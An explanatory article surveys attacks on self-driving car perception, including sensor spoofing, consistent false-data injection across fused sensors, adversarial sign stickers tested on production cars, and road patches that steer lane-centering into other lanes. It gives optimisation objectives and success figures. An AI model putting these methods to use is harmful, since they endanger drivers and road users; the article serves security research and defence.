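# How attacks on sensors and sensor fusion give self-driving cars a false but consistent scene model

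## How a self-driving car builds its scene model, and how the model can agree with itself and be wrong

A self-driving car decides how to steer and brake using a scene model, a computed description of the objects, lanes, signs and free space around it and of its own position among them. Software turns measurements from cameras, laser scanners and radars into statements such as "a car, 30 m ahead, same lane", and the programs that choose a path use only those statements. When a statement is false, these programs can work correctly and still choose a path that is wrong for the real road.

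Some errors come from dirt, fog or worn parts, and others from deliberate attacks. An attacker can put a sticker on a sign, aim a laser at a sensor or leave an odd-shaped object on the road, and researchers have measured the effects of such attacks in many studies. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), reviewed 48 of these studies and found that most attack a single sensor. But many self-driving cars compare several kinds of sensor, so the others may reveal a false reading from one. Whether they do depends on how the software combines the sensors and what exactly it compares.

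### One frame, from sensor to steering

Suppose another car is driving 30 m ahead of a self-driving car on a straight road. The data that the self-driving car's sensors collect at one moment is called a frame, and it passes through a chain of programs called the stack. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey of sensor attacks, describes the usual stack as perception, localization, prediction, planning and control. It leaves out some newer designs, which train a single network to go from sensor data to driving actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) argues that even such a design must perceive, reason and act in some form.

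The colours and shapes in a camera image let software tell a car from a van or read a sign. Each pixel gives a precise direction but no distance, so a car 1.8 m wide at 30 m fills as much of the image as an object of the same shape, twice as wide, at 60 m. Software has to infer depth from assumed sizes, from where the wheels meet the road or from a second camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of depth information among the camera's main limits, along with sensitivity to lighting and weather.

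LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. The division by 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. For the car 30 m ahead, t is about 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 67 nanoseconds would change the measured distance by 10 m. A full scan returns a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the vehicle. The points give accurate shape and distance, even in the dark, but far less information than an image about what an object is. Fog, rain and light-absorbing surfaces weaken or scatter the pulses.

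Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz, and uses the reflections to measure the distance, direction and relative speed of objects. It works at night and copes well with bad weather. But it captures little detail, and waves that bounce off a second surface can produce a ghost target, an object that isn't there. To estimate its own position, the car also uses a satellite receiver and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and it often matches its sensor data against a detailed map.

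These sensors take readings at different rates. According to Gammelli and colleagues, inertial sensors typically deliver hundreds of readings a second, cameras a few tens and satellite receivers fewer than ten. The software therefore has to match each reading to the time the sensor took it. At 30 m/s, ignoring a delay of 30 milliseconds causes a position error of 0.9 m.

Next, a detector, usually a neural network, searches the data for objects. From the image it produces a 2D box around each object, a label and a confidence score; from the point cloud, it produces a 3D box and a score. Sensor fusion combines data from the sensors into one estimate. A tracker then attaches that estimate to a track, the system's record of one object's position and velocity over successive frames. Before each update, the tracker predicts where the object should now be, and it accepts a new detection only if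 it falls close enough to the prediction, a step called gating. Many trackers confirm a new object only after several detections within a few frames, and they keep a confirmed object for a short time after detections stop. These rules suppress flicker, but they also mean that a false object that lasts long enough is confirmed and kept in the same way as a real one.

The prediction stage uses the tracks to extrapolate where each road user will go, the planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the correctness of the output before it. Errors can therefore pass from one stage to the next. But Zhang and colleagues stress that an attack that fools one component may still do no harm, because fusion, tracking or the traffic situation can absorb the error before the car moves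 differently.

### Early and late fusion of the car ahead

Under late fusion, separate detectors process the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud, and the system combines their detections. The camera detector draws a 2D box around the car, and the LiDAR detector draws a 3D box around it at 30 m. The fusion program projects the 3D box into the image and computes the overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the program treats the two detections as one car, for example taking the label from the camera and most of the distance information from the LiDAR. If a box has no match, the program follows a preset rule to keep the object, drop it or lower its confidence score.

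Early fusion merges the sensor data before any detector has found a car. A calibration matrix, which encodes the two sensors' relative position and orientation, projects the points into the camera's view, as *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes for radar. This gives some pixels a distance and some points a colour. One network then examines the combined data and outputs one box for a car 30 m ahead. Reviews such as *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguish a mid-level variant, in which a separate network first processes each sensor's data. The system then merges the features, which are the intermediate numerical summaries those networks compute. It has not yet detected any objects when it merges them, so for the purpose of attacks the mid-level variant belongs with early fusion.

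Early fusion can use evidence that would be too weak in either sensor alone, but the raw data fit together only if the sensors are precisely calibrated. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates merging features as less sensitive to calibration, and late fusion as modular and robust when one sensor partly fails. However, late fusion loses detail, so if a detector misses a car, the fusion program has little data from which to recover it.

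Late fusion produces two separate findings about the same car, which a program can compare to detect an attack. Early fusion produces only one finding, and a conflict between the image and the points may be lost in the network's calculations. Neither design is inherently safe. Khan and colleagues observe that the rules for reconciling sensors can themselves become a target.

### What an attacker can change

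An adversarial perturbation is a change to the scene, a sensor signal or sensor data, chosen to make the system err. Random dirt on a sign rarely forms a pattern that confuses a detector, but an attacker can search for one.

In a physical attack, the attacker changes the world or the signal that reaches a sensor, for instance with a printed patch or by spoofing, which is sending false signals that the sensor accepts as real measurements. A digital attack alters the recorded data directly, often to simulate a physical attack at lower cost. The simulation can make an attack look more effective than it would be on the road, because an attacker can set every pixel in a file to any value, while the same physical patch has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. Zhang and colleagues count these changes among the main obstacles for camera attacks.

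Attacks also differ in what they do to the scene model. An injection attack adds an object that doesn't exist, called a phantom object, and the usual danger is that the car brakes hard for no reason. A removal attack makes a real object disappear from the model, and the car may drive into it.

Studies differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target's inner workings, such as the weights of its neural network, while a black-box attacker has to learn about the target from outside. The distinction also applies to hardware. In white-box attacks on radar, the attacker already knows the parameters of the transmitted signal, whereas a black-box attacker has to estimate them by observation.

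Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion. These criteria vary so much that comparing rates between studies is risky. One study may count the frames in which a detector missed a car, while another may count the test drives that ended in a collision. A detector that misses the car in 90% of frames at ten frames a second still detects it about once a second. Whether that is enough to avoid a crash depends on the tracker and the planner.

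### True, contradictory, or consistently false

With the car truly 30 m ahead, the scene model can be in one of three states.

It can be true: camera and LiDAR both put the car at about 30 m, and so does the fused estimate.

The scene model can be false and contradictory. The camera still indicates 30 m but the LiDAR indicates 40 m, so any single distance the software computes from the two will probably be wrong. But a program that checks for this disagreement can give the suspect sensor less weight, slow the car down or ask a human to take over.

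A scene model is internally consistent if it passes every comparison the system makes between its sensors, between moments in time and with its map, whether or not it is true. In a false but consistent model, both sensors might indicate a car at 40 m, the track might have followed the car smoothly at that distance for several seconds, and the map might show an ordinary lane there.

This last state is the hardest to notice because nothing triggers a response from the software. The measurements are the same as those from a real car at 40 m, so a check that accepts the real car must also accept the false one. Only information from outside the measurements being compared can distinguish the two cases. It could come from another sensor that the attack did not reach, another vehicle, or a passenger looking through the windscreen.

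### How a large error can leave no residual

When two sensors measure the same distance, the standard estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise sensor. If the weights are equal, it is the plain mean. The residual is the difference between a measurement and the value the estimate predicts for it.

| | Camera | LiDAR | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m | 0 and 0 |
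| LiDAR shifted by 10 m | 30 m | 40 m | 35 m | −5 m and +5 m |
| Both shifted by 10 m | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m | 0 and 0 |

Shifting the LiDAR alone moves the estimate by 5 m and leaves 5 m residuals that reveal the conflict, while shifting both sensors moves the estimate by 10 m and leaves no residuals to reveal the shift.

Real measurements contain noise, so systems raise an alarm only above a threshold. Suppose each sensor has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 m. The usual test divides each squared residual by the squared typical error and adds the results, which gives 25 + 25 = 50 for the LiDAR-only shift. A threshold that allows false alarms in 1% of cases is about 6.6, so this shift would clearly trigger the alarm. A LiDAR shift of up to about 3.6 m would usually pass, at least when the noise is small, and would move the estimate by up to 1.8 m. A single corrupted sensor can therefore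 hide a modest error in the noise, but hiding a large error requires matching errors in both sensors.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general form. Write the unknown quantities as a vector x and the measurements as z = Hx + e, where the matrix H states what each sensor should read for a given x, and e is noise. The estimate x̂ is the best weighted fit to z, and the residual is z − Hx̂. Now let an attacker add an error a = Hc, where c is any change to the unknowns. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

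z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

the same as before. If the original data passed the test, so do the false data, whatever the size of c. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) spells out that every component of the residual stays the same, so a finer inspection of the individual residuals would not help.

For the two sensors, x is a single distance and H is a column of two ones. The error (10, 10) equals H times 10, so it does not change the residuals. The LiDAR-only error (0, 10) splits into (5, 5) and (−5, 5). The first part fits the model and moves the estimate by 5 m. The second fits no distance and appears as the residuals in the table. With a single sensor, every error fits some distance, so the residual is always zero.

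To stay consistent over time, c has to describe a believable motion. If both sensors' readings jump by 10 m between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the readings match but imply that the car ahead suddenly pulled away at 100 m/s, and the tracker's gate will reject them. The shift must either be present when the object first comes into view or grow slowly.

The theorem comes from power grids and assumes linear measurements, but the relation between a scene and a camera image is far from linear. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026), also about power grids, gives a version that does not need linearity. Its residual is a distance between the measurements and the set of all measurements that some physically possible state could produce. An attack that changes the data but keeps it within this set leaves the distance at zero.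 Xiao and Weng conclude that comparing measurements with one another cannot be the only defence.

The limit on detection carries over to cars, but the attacker's situation is quite different. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows H and can overwrite meter readings. In a test grid with 1,122 meters, altering only 10 was enough in most cases to plant a chosen error in one quantity. Attackers on a road can rarely overwrite sensor readings, so they have to find an object, a pattern of light or a signal whose effects on camera and LiDAR match. How often they can do this has to be measured in experiments on attacks that reach all the sensors.

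### Redundancy and the premise of independence

The argument for using several sensors is that they are unlikely to all fail at once. If a camera system and a LiDAR system each miss the car ahead in 1% of situations, and their failures are independent, both miss it in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of situations, or 0.01%. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) bases its safety argument on this calculation, but adds that it holds only if each subsystem could do the job alone. If a car combines all its sensors in one channel, their coverage overlaps but they aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't apply.

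Perfect independence between subsystems is hard to achieve even without an attacker, so *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes approximate independence. If three subsystems vote and each is wrong with probability at most p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3cp², where c measures how much more often two of them fail together than independence would predict. With p at 1% and c at 1, this bound is 0.03%. The argument for a small c is that different sensors fail for different reasons. Metal objects may confuse a radar but not a camera. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR, but the camera may miss a real object while the LiDAR detects one that isn't there.

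In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether redundant neural networks make independent errors and found that their errors were correlated. Even for networks with different designs and separate training data, the correlation was close to 0.60. If two detectors with 1% error rates had that correlation, they would fail together in about 0.6% of cases, 60 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Using different sensors lowered the correlation but did not eliminate it. These "sensors" were flat projections of 3D digits, and the experiments used small academic image sets, so the 0.60 figure should not be applied to cars.

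An attacker not only makes the sensors' failures more correlated but also makes the 1% failure rates inapplicable. Those rates describe ordinary driving, when mud, glare and stray reflections affect each sensor by chance, whereas an attacker chooses the place, moment and cause of a failure. If one object on the road reliably deceives both camera and LiDAR, the chance that both fail in front of it is nearly as high as the chance that one does. The 0.01% joint failure rate applies only to roads without such an object.

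The fusion formula also assumes that, given the true scene, the sensors' errors are independent. It therefore multiplies the evidence from the sensors and treats each additional reading as new confirmation. Two sensors with a typical error of 1 m each yield a fused estimate with a stated error of 0.7 m. That figure depends only on the sensors' assumed precision, not on their readings, so the system gives the same stated error for the false 40 m as it would for the true 30 m.

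## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues note in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) that cameras are often a car's only source of information about signs, lane markings and traffic lights. A misread sign may therefore not conflict with anything else in the scene model, as with a reading from a single distance sensor. Researchers have also tested sign attacks on commercial cars, so the laboratory figures can be checked against real products.

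### Optimising a pattern for many distances and angles

The attacker starts with a neural network that recognises signs, then searches for a pattern that makes it fail. A program pastes a trial pattern onto a picture of a sign, runs the network and computes how a small change in each pixel's colour would alter the output. It then shifts the colours in the direction that helps the attacker, and repeats these steps many times.

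A pattern optimised on one photograph may fail on the next, so the search has to average over many views. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced a well-known method of this kind, called RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations). It looks for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over views x of J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*).

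The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term, with weight λ, keeps the change small. N(δ) penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. T turns and scales the pattern to fit each view x. J measures how far the output of the network f is from the attacker's goal y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". The views included real photographs taken from different distances and angles, as well as images with artificially changed brightness and cropping.

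Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network they had built classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed with a phone from a moving car. They cropped each image to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign itself.

A year later, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to networks that both locate and classify objects. The main target, YOLO v2, divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each, so any of 1,805 boxes could reveal the sign. To hide the sign, the search lowers the highest stop-sign score among all the boxes until it falls below the detection threshold. To create a false sign, it first raises a box's score for containing any object, then that box's score for "stop sign".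 The search also moves and rotates the sign at random, because a pattern optimised for one position failed in others.

Outdoors, the stickers hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of frames, starting from 30 feet (9 m) away. They hid it from Faster R-CNN, a detector not used in the search, in only 18.9%. Stickers meant to cause false stop sign detections on an office wall or cupboard worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

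The drop from 63.5% to 18.9% matters because carmakers keep their networks secret. An attacker usually has to rely on a transfer attack, optimising the pattern on a public network and hoping that it also fools the one in the car.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such transfers on four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they tested, labelling them only C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gives five pairings of car and sign type.

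The researchers tried RP2 and two later hiding attacks, SIB and FTE. They optimised each on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. None of the three had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them and checked the results against the original papers. Their version of RP2, for example, hid a sign in 60.5% of frames, close to the published 63.5%.

The researchers ran the tests on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove the car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign three times, at 5 mph and from about 50 m away. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

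Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE, with a published rate of 89.8%, failed on every car, while RP2, which worked on C2, had the lowest published rate of the three attacks.

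The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the original papers mostly counted frames and Wang and colleagues counted drives. Three runs are also few. Three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%, although it is unlikely that many of the 28 failed combinations have rates near that. The 6.67% is also an average over cars that behaved very differently, so the relevant figure for an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign from C2 and knows which pattern to use is 100%.

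Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of all five candidate brands, so they are assuming that one model represents everything a brand sells.

### Spatial memorization

One reason for the many failures may be how the cars store detected signs. Object trackers usually keep an object for at most three seconds after they stop detecting it. To test how long the cars keep a sign, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot.

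C2, C3 and C4 still had the sign in memory in every run. A stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed the place where it had stood, and a speed limit appeared when the car reached that place. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization, meaning that the system stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that location, however long that takes. C1 showed no such memory.

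This design is sensible for real signs, because a lorry may block the view of a stop sign just before the junction, and the car should still know that the sign is there. But since a single detection is enough to put a sign in memory, a pattern that creates a false sign has to work only once, while a pattern that hides a real sign must fool the detector at every moment when the system could store it.

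### How memory favours false signs

Suppose the car has n chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack fools the detector each time with probability p, independently. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 chances, a hiding pattern that works 90% of the time succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. An appearing pattern that works 10% of the time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

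Wang and colleagues use a more detailed version. They divide the distance d over which a detector normally sees the sign into k equal bands, and measure the share of frames f₁, f₂, …, fₖ in which the attack works in each band. If the car travels at speed v and needs t seconds to store a sign, the approach contains m = d/(vt) chances to store it. Their success rates for hiding and appearing attacks are

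SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₖ)^(m/k)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₖ)]^(m/k).

If the attack works equally well in every band, these reduce to the simple model with n = m. Otherwise, one weak band can make a hiding attack fail. Against the detector it was optimised on, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, and its SysHA was 6.6%. The number of chances the detector gets also depends on speed here, so a hiding attack has to succeed fewer times when the car is faster.

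Results for SIB, which has both a hiding and an appearing version, show how far the two measures can diverge:

| SIB attack | Share of frames fooled | Calculated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, same detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, transfer to other detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, same detector | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Appearing, transfer to other detectors | 31.7% | 64.2% |

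When memory is taken into account, the appearing attack is about five times as likely as the hiding attack to succeed on detectors it was not optimised for. The hiding attack looks stronger when success is measured by frames.

The percentages in the last column are rough estimates. Wang and colleagues calculated them from frames filmed outdoors and did not test them by driving a car. Because they knew only that the cars can store a sign within one second, they averaged over storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second. The storage time greatly affects the result. At 25 mph, RP2's measured frame rates give a SysHA of about 10% if storage takes one second and practically zero if it takes 0.05 seconds.

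Both the simple model and the published formulas multiply probabilities as if successive moments were independent. But neighbouring frames look much alike, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. This makes it easier to hide a sign, and harder to make one appear, than the formulas imply. The results for C2 are consistent with this. If its detector had missed the sign with a probability of 90% at each of 20 independent moments, the attack would have had only about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in all three runs. The detector more likely failed on those two patterns along nearly the whole approach.

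The low test speed may also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph, but only 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If a pattern fools the detector 90% of the time and the car stores a sign in one second, SysHA is about 9% at the lower speed and 62% at the higher one. Wang and colleagues drove slowly because of the car park's speed limit, and stickers might succeed more often on an ordinary street than the 6.67% in their tests.

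Spatial memorization cannot explain all the failures, because six of the 28 failed combinations were on C1, a car without it. Wang and colleagues describe it only as one potential major factor.

### False signs on production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on cars, so the advantage of false signs had been calculated but not tested on cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tested false signs on two production cars from leading brands. Its method, DiffSign, uses an image generator that turns written descriptions into pictures. DiffSign searches for attack images by adjusting the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels, and the results look like logos or street art.

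DiffSign exploits the fact that people rely more than detectors on the text of a stop sign. When Ma and colleagues removed the text from generated stop signs, 19% of human answers identified a stop sign, while the detector found one in 82% of images. In another test, 21% of 121 participants took DiffSign's patterns for real signs.

In the road tests, the patterns imitated a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers drove past each set-up ten times, cleared the car's memory between runs and watched the display from the back seat. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs. This result is to be expected given spatial memorization, but it cannot be compared directly with the 6.67% for hiding, because the method and the signs were different and the cars may have been too.

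A false stop sign on the display also does not necessarily mean that the car will stop. In a simulated drive, DiffSign's stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, whereas SIB's never did. Ma and colleagues explain that the detector recognised SIB's pattern only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA counts a detection at any distance as a success, so it can overstate the effect on driving. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes an attack in which pedestrians walking close together carry patterns that a detector mistakes for a stop sign. Several patterns often fooled the detector but did not make the vehicle stop, and the reason is still unknown.

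Two other recent attacks were tested on photographs rather than on a production car. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, confine the pattern to a thin ring along the sign's edge, where drivers are less likely to notice it. They photographed A4 prints with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 m away. The prints fooled the network they were optimised on in 78.3% of cases and three others in 43% to 52%. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested RP2 again with two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, photographed from less than 5 m away. Four standard image classifiers, including two of the newer transformer type, classified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases.

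Infrared light can change how a sign looks to many cameras without changing how it looks to people. Kühr and colleagues mounted a rotating infrared display on a sign. An attacker can switch it on remotely for a chosen car, but it is suited only to dawn or night and needs a camera without an infrared filter. They tested it outside the laboratory at distances of up to 20 m, on 12 image-recognition models rather than a carmaker's system. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) also tested recognition models, with the aim of making them mistake one sign for a particular other sign, such as a speed limit for the highest or lowest limit. Making them mistake a stop sign for a speed limit was hardest, probably because the two look so different.

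When an attack changes a sign's meaning, the effect of the system's memory depends on which reading it keeps, a design choice that outsiders can't see. If it keeps the first, the attack has to work at long range. If later readings replace earlier ones, the system uses the last speed limit it reads before the car passes the sign.

Two defence studies from August 2026 used moving vehicles, but with the researchers' own cameras or software. *AdROD* filmed a stop sign with a printed patch from a vehicle approaching from 20 m away on a private road. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* drove a test vehicle towards an altered stop sign from 50 m away, and the pattern fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m. On a car with spatial memorization, a hiding attack that works only at some distances would fail as soon as the detector recognised the sign at any other distance.

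### What could contradict a sign

A map that lists a stop sign at a junction would contradict a camera that detects none. Wang and colleagues tested cars with temporary signs on a car park roof, which no map contains, so a map could not have helped. It is unclear whether the cars would have used one on a public road. For 12 of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, the official websites and manuals mention only the camera.

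Maps are less useful against false signs. An unmapped sign may be new or put up temporarily for roadworks, so a car that ignored every unmapped sign would ignore some real ones. A map can still show that a sign is implausible, for example if it gives a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. An attacker can avoid this check by choosing a believable sign, such as a 30 km/h limit on a street where the real limit is 50 km/h.

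Other traffic is weaker evidence. If several cars pass a stop sign without slowing, the sign may be false, but the drivers may also be breaking the law. There is also often no traffic ahead to observe.

LiDAR can confirm that an object is present where the camera detects a sign, but its point cloud describes only shapes, so it can't confirm what the sign means. A 25 mph sign and a 45 mph sign have the same metal plate and the same kind of post, and a thin sticker doesn't change the shape of either. If a sticker hides a stop sign from the camera, the LiDAR may still detect the plate, but at a distance too few points fall on it to show reliably that it has eight sides. If a poster on a wall shows a false sign, the LiDAR correctly detects a flat surface where the camera sees one, so the data from the two sensors match even though the sign is false.

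Two networks can also disagree about the same camera image. In the test with the altered stop sign, a second network, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, still found the sign at 25 m and 20 m. The pattern had been optimised only against the box-drawing detector, so comparing the two outputs exposed the attack. An attacker who knows about the comparison can optimise the pattern against both networks.

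The system could also use later frames to reject a false sign. In the memory test, however, three of the cars kept the sign in memory while facing an empty roadside for up to a minute. The rule that preserves a real stop sign when a lorry blocks it also preserves a false one that appeared for only a second, so discarding every sign that is out of view would remove both.

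## Altered lane markings and road surfaces

A misread lane directly changes where the car steers, unlike a misread sign, which gives it a wrong rule. Lane centering, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane, usually finds the lane with a front camera. It is common in Level 2 systems, which can steer and brake but need a driver ready to take over at any moment.

### From lane lines to steering

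*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides lane centering into three steps. First, a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines in the camera image, and the software fits a smooth curve to each set. The software then draws a desired path midway between the two curves and computes the steering angle needed to follow it. Finally, the car turns its steering towards that angle, but only by a limited amount at a time.

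OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. Its lane detector processes 20 frames a second, and the steering angle can change by at most 1.25° from one frame to the next. At 45 mph, that change moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm, so one misread frame is harmless and an attack has to work on many frames in a row.

Software can check whether a detected lane has a normal width, a possible curvature and a shape that changes smoothly over time. A false lane can pass all three checks. Let y_L(d) and y_R(d) be the sideways positions of the left and right lines at a distance d ahead. The desired path is

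ρ(d) = ½[y_L(d) + y_R(d)].

If an attack adds the same bend b(d) to both lane lines, the path changes from ρ(d) to ρ(d) + b(d), but the lane width, y_L(d) − y_R(d), stays the same. As with the 10 m shift of both camera and LiDAR, the estimate moves without producing a residual.

Suppose the road is straight, the lane is 3.6 m wide and b(d) = d²/1,000, in metres. At 30 m ahead, both lines appear 0.9 m too far to one side. The false lane is still 3.6 m wide and curves with a radius of 500 m, like many real roads. As with the false distance to a car ahead, the error must not appear suddenly between frames. A car following the false lane at 65 mph (29 m/s) would drift 0.74 m sideways within 27 m, in slightly under a second, which is about the gap between a Toyota RAV4 and the lane line on each side. A tighter bend would take the car out of its lane sooner, but a program could reject such a bend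 as impossible on a motorway.

Both lines also come from the same network and the same image, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### The Dirty Road Patch

At the 2021 USENIX Security conference, Sato and colleagues presented an attack designed for roads with normal lane lines. Their Dirty Road Patch imitates a stained asphalt repair, 5.4 m wide and usually 24 to 36 m long. The stains are grey and darker than the lane markings, and the researchers redraw any real lines the patch covers in the same place, so drivers can still see the correct lane.

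The attack is white-box, and it also requires a recording of one normal drive along the target road. The search can't simply average over views, as RP2 does for signs, because each misread frame turns the car slightly and changes what the camera records next. A program therefore works through the recorded frames in order:

1. It converts the frame to a view from above and adds the trial patch.
2. It shifts and rotates this view to match the car's simulated position, then converts it back to a camera image.
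3. It runs the lane-centering software on the image to get a steering angle.
4. It uses a simple model of the car's motion to compute the position at the next frame.

After the last frame, the program computes which changes to the stains would bend the path further. It averages these changes over all frames, giving more weight to frames where the patch fills more of the image, then alters the patch and starts again. Because it can't trace a pixel's effect through the steering controller, it uses the pixel's effect on the path instead. To push the car to the left, it increases the sum of the path's slopes across all distances and frames, with a penalty for visible stains.

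Taking the car's drift into account made the attack much more successful. With a patch area 12 m long, the method succeeded in 66% of cases, compared with 0% for a patch optimised on varied views of a single frame and 2.5% for a drawn white line. At 36 m, the full method always succeeded, while the two simpler attacks worked about half the time. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also rates drawn lines as less effective, but describes them as a serious threat because they are easier to deploy.

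The main test used OpenPilot version 0.7.0 and 40 recorded drives, and for each drive the researchers tried once to steer the car left and once to steer it right. They counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time. This required a drift of 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a narrower local road. Between 97.5% and 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on how visible the stains were, and the attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

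The researchers also ran three other tests, which cover different parts of the chain from patch to crash:

| Test | Source of the false lane | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Patch added to recorded images | A calculated car position | 97.5–100% left the lane in time |
| Model road, scale 1:12 | Printed patch in front of a real camera | Nothing | Steering command of 24.5° left instead of 0.9° right |
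| Driving simulator | Patch on a simulated road | A simulated car | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry | False lane data inserted into the software | A real car at 28 mph | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in 0 of 10 without the attack |

The Camry test used no patch on the road. It shows what a real car does when its lane data are false, but not that a printed patch can make them false while the car is moving. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to safety concerns and a lack of access to a private test site.

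All the tests also used OpenPilot. Patches optimised on one version worked on other versions in 63% of cases on average. They may not work as well on other driving systems, because the sign attacks that failed on commercial cars had also transferred well between public networks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) contrasts the same two lines of research and calls for closed-loop tests on real hardware.

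The Camry's safety functions gave little protection. The lane departure warning stayed silent in all ten runs because it used the same false lane data as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged.

### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an earlier test on a production car, a Tesla Model S with software from 2018. The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line. When they added strong noise around the line in a camera image, the detector missed the line, but weaker noise had almost no effect. On the road, patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest change that worked was conspicuous enough to alert a driver. The lab concluded that the detector was robust,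 perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

A detector that can complete a broken line may also mistake a few marks for a line. Three small squares added to a camera image produced a false lane with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the road at a junction and drove across it using Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centering function. The car treated the stickers as the continuation of its right-hand line. Halfway across, it mistook the real left-hand line of the road ahead for its right-hand line and entered the oncoming lane.

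The lab doesn't report the number of runs or the success rate, so its test shows only that the attack was possible with that software. The location probably helped, because the stickers lay in a gap between real lines, whereas Sato and colleagues drew their false lines on roads that already had real ones.

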